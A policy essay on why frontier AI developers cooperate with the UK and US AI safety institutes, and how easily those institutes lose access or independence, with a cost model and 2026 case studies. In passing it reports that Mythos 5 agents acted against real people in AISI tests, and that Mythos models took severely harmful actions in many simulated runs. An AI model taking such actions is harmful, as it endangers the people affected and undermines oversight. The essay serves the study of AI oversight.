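
Scharpf (1994), in *Games Real Actors Could Play*, sought to explain why the modern world has more coordination than markets, communities and direct orders would seem to produce. Part of the answer is that many negotiations take place inside a hierarchy. Two department heads who disagree over a budget, for example, have good reason to settle if their boss would otherwise decide for them, even if the boss never intervenes.

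Börzel (2010) explains in *Governance with/out Government* that a government can encourage companies to cooperate by threatening to pass a law. Cooperation takes time and money, so a company may prefer to do nothing. But a voluntary agreement looks more attractive when the alternative is a law that the company did not write. The threat also discourages the company from breaking the agreement later.

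The government, however, has less need to bargain the more easily it can pass a law. Börzel therefore expects voluntary cooperation to work best when the government is strong enough for companies to take the threat of a law seriously, but not so strong that it would rather legislate.

A state too weak to legislate most needs companies' voluntary help but is the least likely to get it, because companies risk little by refusing. Companies may also doubt that an unstable government will keep its promises. Officials with few resources may avoid working closely with companies for fear that the companies will control them.

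Börzel and Risse (2010) argue in *Governance without a state* that researchers have overlooked substitutes for the threat of a law. Some of Börzel's examples come from South Africa, where multinational companies invested heavily in fighting HIV/AIDS. A business that depends on something the state fails to provide, such as a healthy workforce, may provide it itself. South African mining companies also put pressure on one another, because a scandal at one could lower the share prices of all. The threat of a law can also come from a foreign government, for example one that regulates what its own companies do abroad.

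Britain is in a weak position to regulate frontier AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that American and Chinese firms, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most frontier models. Parliament could still set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but a developer could respond by leaving the market.

### What happened in other industries

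Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary environmental commitments in the European plastics and paper industries. They found that the threat of legislation prompted companies to regulate themselves. Once the companies had headed off a law, however, the threat faded, and they carried out their commitments under weak control. How well each industry then performed depended on its market incentives.

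If AI developers behave similarly, a government has the most influence over them just before they sign an agreement. A developer could agree to testing while a bill looks likely to pass, then give the testers three days instead of eight after the bill fails. This would probably not break any promise, since none of the published agreements specifies a minimum testing period.

A threat to legislate can also backfire. In a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, Niclas Meyer examined the intermodal transport industry, which moves containers between ships, trains and lorries. The European Commission suddenly threatened to legislate while the industry was regulating itself. Companies found the threat very credible, and the EU institutions had fairly strong control over the industry's own process, so the theory predicted success, but the threat was counterproductive. This can happen,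 for example, when companies that expect to benefit from a law stop compromising with their rivals and lobby for it.

### A simple model

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to let an institute test its models. Let *c* be the cost of cooperating, including staff time and the risk of a leak, and let *L* be what a law would cost the company. The chance of a law is *p₀* if the company refuses and *p₁* if it cooperates. If the company cares only about these costs, it will cooperate when

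*c* < (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L*

The right-hand side is the expected saving from making a law less likely. Suppose cooperation costs a company £2 million and a law would cost it £40 million. If cooperating cuts the chance of a law from 30% to 20%, it saves the company £4 million on average, so the company cooperates. If the chance falls only from 5% to 3%, the saving is £800,000 and the company refuses. With these costs, cooperation is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a law by more than five percentage points.

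| Situation | Chance of a law if the company refuses | Chance if it cooperates | Expected saving | Does it cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law is a real possibility | 30% | 20% | £4 million | Yes |
| A law is unlikely | 5% | 3% | £0.8 million | No |
| A law is almost certain | 98% | 96% | £0.8 million | No |
| Two companies share the credit | 30% | 25% | £2 million | Only breaks even |
| Five companies share the credit | 30% | 28% | £0.8 million | No |
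| The tests alarm ministers | 30% | 33% | −£1.2 million | No |

The company has as little reason to cooperate when a law is nearly certain as when it is very unlikely, because in both cases cooperating would barely change whether the law passes. The company might still cooperate if that made the law cheaper to comply with. If working with AISI cut the cost of complying with an inevitable law from £40 million to £35 million, the company would save £5 million, more than it would spend on cooperating.

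Companies can free-ride because they benefit when others lower the chance of a law, even if they refuse to cooperate themselves. Suppose five companies can each lower that chance by two percentage points. If all five cooperate, each saves £4 million and pays £2 million, leaving it £2 million better off. But a company that refuses while the other four cooperate saves £3.2 million and pays nothing. All five may therefore refuse, even though each would be better off if they all cooperated.

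A government can reduce this problem by threatening to legislate if even one company refuses. In the example, a single refusal would then return the chance of a law to 30%. Refusing would cost a company £4 million and save it only £2 million, so each company would have reason to cooperate if it expected the others to.

A British law can also cost a developer no more than it earns from British customers, because it would stop selling there rather than comply with a law that cost more. If it earns £15 million from them, a ten-percentage-point fall in the chance of a law is worth at most £1.5 million to it, which is less than the £2 million cost of cooperating.

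The theory tends to neglect the possibility in the last row of the table. On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham quoted the letter to MPs the next day when he called for international limits, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Developers that gave AISI access to their models and staff may have helped it reach that view. If so, cooperating might have been a mistake for a company whose only aim was to avoid regulation.

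### Britain's postponed bill

The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Labour won the election that July. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, the new government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation but did not list an AI bill. In November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would come within the next year that would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

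Ministers put the bill off in 2025. Press reports in February said they did so partly to stay close to the Trump administration, and by June ministers were planning a broader bill for a later session of Parliament. In July 2026 Burnham's new government faced questions in the House of Lords about disbanding DSIT, which had been AISI's parent ministry. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, reported that the government was under pressure to clarify its AI strategy and funding. This upheaval is very unlikely to have brought a bill closer.

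Pressure for a law grew in the autumn. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, but that the government had said this was not the right approach. A week later, Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration on keeping AI under human control.

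Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister and a member of the Cabinet, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who thought this overstated. A company that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. The argument also gives developers little reason to cooperate with AISI, since most train their models elsewhere.

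On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model or stop its release. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a developer's own safety assessment differs from the public one.

On 30 November, Burnham proposed four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He wants the G20 countries to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. Asked about a British AI bill, he indicated that common principles should come first, and the government has set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He acknowledged that governments might have to introduce some safeguards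 before the summit.

In the meantime, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) only asks companies to be transparent and responsible, and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Even if a British law is now more likely eventually, a developer could reasonably conclude that one is unlikely before 2028, which is a long time for a company that releases a new model every few months.

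Developers were willing to cooperate without an imminent law. They began letting AISI test their models under the previous Conservative government, which had said it would not rush to regulate. DSIT signed all three of its published memoranda with developers in 2025, while ministers were postponing the bill. If the prospect of a law were the main reason for cooperation, developers should have been most helpful in late 2024 and less so as the bill was delayed, but the record is mixed.

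Anthropic gave AISI less access over time: eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, three working days with the next model, and no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. This decline resembles the weaker control that Héritier and Eckert found once a threat had passed. But faster release schedules could also explain the shorter tests, the one refusal could have many causes, and three models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

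### American orders without a licensing law

President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI says that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release. American developers may still have something to fear, because the text in the Federal Register leaves intact any authority that departments already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls, as it did that year against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

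The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer. The article attributes the decision to block Mythos and Fable to a struggle among cabinet members, presidential advisers and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to reopen access.

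The White House also influenced who could use a model early. Anthropic and OpenAI had each been choosing which organisations got early access to some powerful models, through programmes called Glasswing and Daybreak. In July 2026 CNBC reported that the companies now needed government approval for their lists (cited in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two anonymous sources disagreed. Their account is plausible because the administration had openly intervened in other releases.

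An order of this kind can be a stronger threat than a law. It can take effect within days, and it can single out one company, so a developer that cooperates does not share the credit with its rivals. If a month's delay would cost a developer $300 million, reducing the chance of that delay by one percentage point would be worth $3 million, enough to pay for a lot of testing.

But the threat gives developers a reason to please the White House, and cooperating with CAISI may do little to please it. Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI when the government restricted its models, but neither the agreement nor CAISI's tests seems to have had much influence on that decision. If a developer believes that cooperating with CAISI won't change the chance of an order, the saving in the model is zero, however costly the order would be.

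In September 2026, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. According to ABC News, the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that Trump told the United Nations the same month that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. Developers could therefore show goodwill by signing, but had little reason to expect the president to support a law if they broke their promises.

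Congress is a separate source of pressure. In mid-2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were drafting the Great American AI Act, which would have authorised $100 million for CAISI and had it license independent auditors. Frontier developers would have needed a licensed auditor but could have ignored the auditor's recommendations. Transformer reported that disagreement over how far the draft should override state laws had all but ended its chances in the current Congress.

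By early December there were three stronger proposals, which Transformer described in a later article. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

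None of the three has become law, and the president's stated views make it harder for any of them to do so. A serious accident could change that quickly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that Congress might do nothing for a while, then become much more interested in strengthening CAISI after "some scary thing happens". Developers could have a reason to cooperate now, since lawmakers might be more lenient after an accident towards a developer with a record of allowing tests.

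### Other reasons to cooperate

Developers may also cooperate to improve their reputations, get useful feedback, win government contracts or influence later rules. A developer can have all these motives at once, but each would probably lead to different behavior.

| Motive | What one would expect to see | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a law | More cooperation as a law becomes likelier, less as it recedes | British agreements continued as the bill receded, though some tests became shorter |
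| Reputation | Well-publicised tests, with less concern for their depth | Developers often name the institutes but rarely publish their results |
| Useful feedback | The most access where an institute has rare skills | OpenAI built special access for AISI's work on biological safeguards |
| Government contracts | More cooperation with governments that buy AI | Anthropic kept its partnership with CAISI after losing federal business |
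| Influence over rules | Support for the institutes and early discussions with ministers | OpenAI has lobbied for CAISI, and developers' leaders have talked with Burnham |

Reputation is probably a better explanation for why developers announce tests than for how much access they give. Börzel notes that public criticism hurts companies most when they have a well-known brand and customers who care about the issue. OpenAI and Anthropic have well-known brands, but few customers know whether AISI had eight days or three to test a model, so a developer can get most of the publicity from a shallow test.

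Developers take on the more demanding work because they want useful feedback. OpenAI spent months strengthening its biological safeguards with AISI and fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. A company that wanted only good publicity or protection from a law would have had little reason to build special access for the testers. The desire for feedback also explains why cooperation continued after the British bill became less likely. But it does not give a developer a reason to accept advice that would prevent a launch, and the institutes' feedback becomes less valuable as other evaluators acquire the same skills.

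Winning government contracts is a plausible motive for developers to cooperate, but there is little direct evidence of it. Britain's memoranda with developers mostly cover subjects such as public services and data centres, so a developer might accept testing as part of a wider relationship with a large customer. CAISI has also agreed to help the main US purchasing agency evaluate AI products. But there is no public evidence that either government has made a contract conditional on pre-deployment access.

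Anthropic's experience is the closest thing to a test of why developers cooperate. In late February 2026 the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, yet in early May a spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the company's partnership with CAISI was continuing. Current federal sales therefore cannot have been its only reason to cooperate, though it may still have hoped to win the business back.

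Wanting to influence later rules is closely related to fearing a law, but it gives a company reason to cooperate even when the law is certain. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. A company might do this because it values CAISI's tests, because it prefers a friendly testing body to a stricter regulator, or both. In Britain, Burnham spoke to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis two days before he announced his principles, and AISI will soon publish proposals for international standards. Developers that already work with AISI are well placed to argue for tests they know they can pass.

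Some people in the industry may want a law. According to the transcript published by Byrne, Burnham told MPs he had heard from some in the AI labs that "intervention is needed", because even they were worried about the pace of development. A developer might accept the burden of a law if its rivals had to bear it too. The simple model, in which companies only want to avoid a law, would then be misleading.

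On balance, developers' wish for feedback best explains why they do the detailed technical work, and their fear of government power probably helps explain why so many signed agreements at all. In the United States, that power currently comes more from the White House's ability to disrupt a release than from any bill. Britain does not seem to have needed a credible bill to get developers to cooperate, although regulation has always remained possible.

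### What the dates of agreements can prove

The timing of some agreements suggests that developers may cooperate partly because they expect regulation. Axios noted that CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI one day after press reports that the Trump administration was considering a system for clearing new models before release. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were announced on 29 August 2024, the same week that California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and made them liable for some disasters. OpenAI had publicly opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should set the rules, so the timing of an agreement with a federal institute was convenient for the company.

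Companies do not negotiate testing agreements overnight, so the May 2026 press reports cannot have started the talks. Developers might have heard about the administration's plans privately and hurried to finish, or officials might have been working on the agreements and the clearance system together. Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed the government that spring, which could have led to both.

AI regulation is also in the news so often that agreements will commonly coincide with news of a possible law by chance. If such news appeared in two weeks out of every three, three agreements signed for unrelated reasons would all fall in those weeks about 30% of the time (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔).

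Dates are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. Labour's promise of a law cannot have caused cooperation that began before it. The threat of SB 1047 cannot have been the only reason OpenAI kept working with CAISI, because California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024 and the tests of o1 went ahead that autumn. In January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the government. Developers kept working with CAISI afterwards, though they may have been trying to build a good relationship with the new administration.

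The course of a negotiation would be better evidence of whether developers cooperate because they expect a law than the date an agreement was announced. Suppose a developer had refused for six months to provide a version of its model without safeguards, then agreed three days after a committee approved a licensing bill. If its rivals changed their positions at the same time and withdrew the access when the bill failed, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. Neither institute has published drafts or minutes that would show this.

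The three bills now in Congress may provide a partial test. If all of them fail and developers then give CAISI less time with their models or more restricted versions of them, that would suggest fear of a law was an important motive. If access stays the same, feedback and reputation would seem more important, though developers would still have reason to worry about the White House.

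## How easily can an institute lose its access or independence?

The White House can disrupt an institute's work as well as a developer's launch. In September 2026, the press reported that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. AISI regained access within weeks, but it had no legal right to that access. CAISI kept its agreements with developers, but three people have led it since April, and its officials now reportedly answer informally to a White House office.

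### Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without AISI

On 1 September Anthropic launched one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is on general release and has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in subjects such as biology and hacking. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, so Anthropic offers it only to vetted users, who at first were all American organisations.

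Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before launch. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The Financial Times reported that similar American organisations had received the model. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed that report and described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

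The model still had some outside testing because METR examined it for Anthropic. Anthropic says outside testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions, so AISI lost a chance to influence the decision on this model.

It is unclear why Anthropic treated this model differently. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad, which suggests the government had a say. But Ticong points out that AISI had been able to test the previous model, Mythos 5, even while it was restricted to selected American organisations. AISI then had its own accident in July, when Mythos 5 agents in its tests acted against real people, and Anthropic responded by pausing some outside cyber evaluations. That might have been a reason to hold back the next model, though there is no public evidence that it was.

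In a simulation run by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that these figures do not predict real-world behaviour. AISI had seen Mythos 5 misbehave and could have checked whether the improvement held in its own tests.

### The White House asks developers to wait

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before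 UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

The American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model".

The security argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws is most dangerous before those flaws are fixed, so it makes sense to let defenders use it first. But AISI is a team of government testers in an allied country, and giving it a model is very different from releasing the model. Its tests can also protect Americans. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The July accident would have been a better reason for caution, but the official does not mention it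 in the published comments.

Accounts differ on how firm the instruction was. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes an order that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The other reports describe a request but don't date it, so it may have come after the model's launch. Whether it was an order or a request may not have mattered much to Anthropic, since the government had imposed export controls on its models in June.

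It is also unclear which models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. If so, the request delayed AISI less than it might seem, because the models were already out when Politico published its story.

### The British response

Britain seems to have objected mostly in private. When the Mythos 5.1 story broke, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic, while the Financial Times reported concern within the government and AISI. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access to the model. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, credits Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, with lobbying privately to restore access.

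If AISI has to wait, its findings may come too late for the developer to fix problems before launch. The larger fear is protectionism, because if American officials always test first and choose how long to take, Britain's knowledge of new dangers depends on American priorities.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), another Reuters story, American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Butcher lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as developers whose unreleased models AISI could test again, although Politico's story had named only the first two.

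The terms of the reversal are not public. Narayan still planned to argue the next day that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves, so Britain does not appear to have dropped its criticism in return. By 10 November AISI was testing an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so access had resumed with at least OpenAI.

### Was it really 17 days?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained its access after 17 days, but that is the time between two news reports, Politico's on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October. The White House must have made its request before Politico's story, and AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's story.

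During those 40 days, AISI could still test any model on public sale and any open-weight model it had the computers to run. Jones reports that it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week the model launched. It could also study Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes as the same model as Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 lets ordinary users search source code for vulnerabilities, so AISI could measure that skill directly.

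However, Fable 5.1 was a poor substitute in tests of the most dangerous abilities, because its safeguards could block the tasks. Suppose AISI gave it 100 hacking tasks, the safeguards blocked 60, and the model solved 30 of the other 40. AISI would know only that the model could solve between 30 and 90 of the tasks. To narrow that range, it would need to get past the safeguards or obtain a version without them.

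The 40 days without Mythos 5.1 disrupted AISI's testing less than they could have at another time, because AISI's own problems had already put its highest-risk cyber evaluations on hold until about 1 October. For about 30 of those days, it might not have run its riskiest tests on the model even if Anthropic had supplied it.

### The dispute of 2024

AISI had trouble getting early access once before. In 2024, press reports said that developers had not given it the access they were thought to have promised, partly because the promises were vague. Newsio's *Britain expands AI safety institute to San Francisco amid scrutiny* (2024) says that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed to open their models to the government to inform research into risks. A company could keep that promise even if it provided a model only after release.

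UK AISI's early publications are consistent with the complaint but do not prove it. Its *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, announced the institute's first technical results, which came from tests of publicly available models that April. The institute might also have been testing unreleased models and keeping the results private. By November it had announced that it had tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment, jointly with the American institute.

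In 2024 AISI mainly had to persuade companies to give it access, which was new and inconvenient for them. By 2026 the companies were used to it, and the obstacle was the US government, whose policy put American testers first. AISI's technical reputation had presumably helped to persuade the companies, but it was less useful against that policy, which needed a minister to address it.

American cooperation also helped AISI in 2024, when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly with CAISI. An American administration could instead make AISI's work harder.

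### Three heads in about three months

CAISI is more exposed to politics than AISI because the White House can choose who runs it. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director. The White House removed him after four days, and Transformer reports that this was partly because of the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic.

Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. Arvind Raman had become director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, on 30 June, and Axios reported that he would also serve as CAISI's acting director. A Commerce Department official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. CAISI still had no permanent head when ABC News carried the Associated Press story on 8 November, more than three months later.

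A temporary director can run tests, but may struggle to make promises to developers or resist pressure from above. Raman also has to manage all of NIST. The White House dismissed Burns within days, so the next director has reason to worry about offending it.

The Associated Press also reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim came from two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

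### Does closeness to power help or harm?

Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, but CAISI has published little about American models, so outsiders would have trouble noticing a change.

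Pressure could also distort reports without anyone editing them. Suppose CAISI's testers find similar weaknesses in two models, one from a company the president likes and one from a company he is feuding with. They might call the first model's weaknesses "manageable" and the second's "serious" because they expect the White House to welcome that. Each report would look reasonable on its own, so only someone who read both could spot the difference.

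Supporters of the new arrangement say it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. When CAISI was further from the White House, it had little influence over the export controls on Mythos, even though Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. White House staff might have paid more attention if they had been used to hearing from CAISI. The case for more money is weaker, because Congress sets CAISI's regular budget and the White House can only request more.

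AISI shows that an institute can be close to the centre of government and still publish uncomfortable findings. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer. AISI nevertheless published a detailed account of its own July accident. Leung's two roles are public, so readers of AISI's work can take them into account. CAISI's reported arrangement is informal, and outsiders don't know what the White House asks for or whether it sees findings before they are final.

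CAISI could get much of the benefit with less risk by briefing the White House regularly and publishing a short summary of each evaluation on a fixed timetable. Officials could then act on a finding early but would find it harder to suppress.

### Which proposals would have helped in 2026?

Several proposals could make the institutes more secure, but they address different problems. The table applies each proposal to AISI's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 and to the turnover at CAISI.

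| Proposal | Would AISI have received Mythos 5.1? | Would CAISI have had steadier leadership? |
|---|---|---|
| A legal basis for the institute | Probably not | Only if the law also limited dismissals |
| A duty on developers to give access | Perhaps, if it covered versions not sold in Britain | No |
| Longer budgets | No | Probably not |
| An agreement between governments | Probably, if the White House was the obstacle | No |
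| Less reliance on pre-deployment tests | No, but the loss would have mattered less | No |

### A legal basis

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee advanced in June, would stop an administration from dropping CAISI's duties at will. It might also help CAISI recruit people who worry that their jobs there would disappear.

The law would not necessarily protect the director from dismissal. Congress would have to add something like a five-year term and a requirement to give reasons for a dismissal, and a president might challenge those limits in court. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of energy, defence or state. The energy department has expertise in national security, and leaving the Commerce Department could ease the tension between testing AI companies and that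 department's mission of promoting growth. But all of these departments answer to the president, so a move alone would do little for CAISI's independence.

eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reported that the AI bill Labour planned in 2024 would have made AISI an arm's-length body. Ministers would have had less control over its daily work, though they would probably still have set its budget and chosen its leaders. AISI might also have lost some of the influence it gets from working inside government. Greater independence from ministers would not have helped in September, when AISI needed a British minister to lobby Washington.

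### A duty to give access

If British law required developers to supply their models for testing, a company could no longer refuse AISI just because the work was inconvenient. In an August Reuters interview reported by Paul Sandle, Narayan said AISI had early access to almost every frontier model under voluntary agreements. He said the government would consider regulation if circumstances changed and regulation seemed likely to help. The White House's request to developers became public the following month.

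The simplest version of such a law would apply to models that a company sells in Britain. It would have covered Fable 5.1 but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to American organisations. Because the two have the same weights, Parliament could close this gap by requiring access to the underlying model without its safeguards whenever a company sells any version of it in Britain. The law would also need a minimum testing period, or a developer could comply by handing over the model the night before launch.

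A legal duty to share models would not settle a conflict between governments. If Britain required a developer to share a model and the United States forbade it, the developer would probably obey the government that could do it more harm, which for an American company is usually its own. It might then release the model later in Britain, or not at all. Developers could also give less of the help that is hard to specify in law, such as the special tools OpenAI built for AISI's work on biological safeguards.

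An American duty would be easier to enforce but would not make CAISI more independent. It would give more power to whoever directs CAISI, so Congress would have good reason to protect the director from political pressure before imposing the duty.

### Longer budgets

A multi-year budget lets an institute hire people for several years and start tests that take months to build. It also makes punishing the institute for an unwelcome finding at the next budget round harder for a government. CAISI would benefit most, since it relies on $10 million a year and a temporary loan. Lawmakers wanted to authorise much more than the $20 million in the June bill, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

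Money does not secure access. AISI had funding planned until 2030, but that did not help when the White House made its request. CAISI had far less money but kept its agreements with developers. A larger budget also would not stop a government from replacing a director or holding back a report.

### Agreements between governments

An agreement with Washington would address the cause of the September interruption most directly. The two institutes already have a memorandum on sharing research and testing models, but it did not prevent the request. A stronger agreement could let both institutes test at the same time, or give American officials a fixed period to test first.

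The length of the American review would matter because developers have so little time before a launch. Suppose a developer can offer a model for testing 20 days before its release. A 14-day American review would leave AISI six days, and a 20-day review would leave it none, even though nobody had refused it access. Testing together would give both institutes the full 20 days, and American officials would immediately see any flaw that AISI found. To reduce the risk of leaks, AISI could run its most sensitive tests on computers that the developer or the US government controls.

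Such an agreement would replace an informal request with known terms, but either government could still withdraw. It would not help if a developer refused access for its own reasons. Institutes in smaller countries would have more trouble getting similar terms because they have less to offer the US government in return.

### Less reliance on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should do more work that does not depend on early access to models. They suggest that it support British testing firms and do research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They think AISI could be an honest broker on such technical questions because it belongs to neither the United States nor China, the two AI superpowers.

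AISI could fall back on work that no foreign government can stop, such as improving its testing software, studying open-weight models or advising a power company on how to use AI agents safely. It could also work more closely with evaluators that have their own access to models. METR, an American nonprofit, examined Mythos 5.1 when AISI could not, although the White House could presumably ask developers to stop METR from passing what it learned to a foreign government.

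The proposal would reduce the harm from an interruption but not the chance of one. It would also be a poor replacement for early tests if more developers release their most dangerous models only to selected customers. AISI can wait a few weeks to test a model that will go on public sale, but it might wait indefinitely for one like Mythos 5.1. If AISI's staff stopped seeing the newest models, they would also gradually lose some of the knowledge that makes their other work useful.
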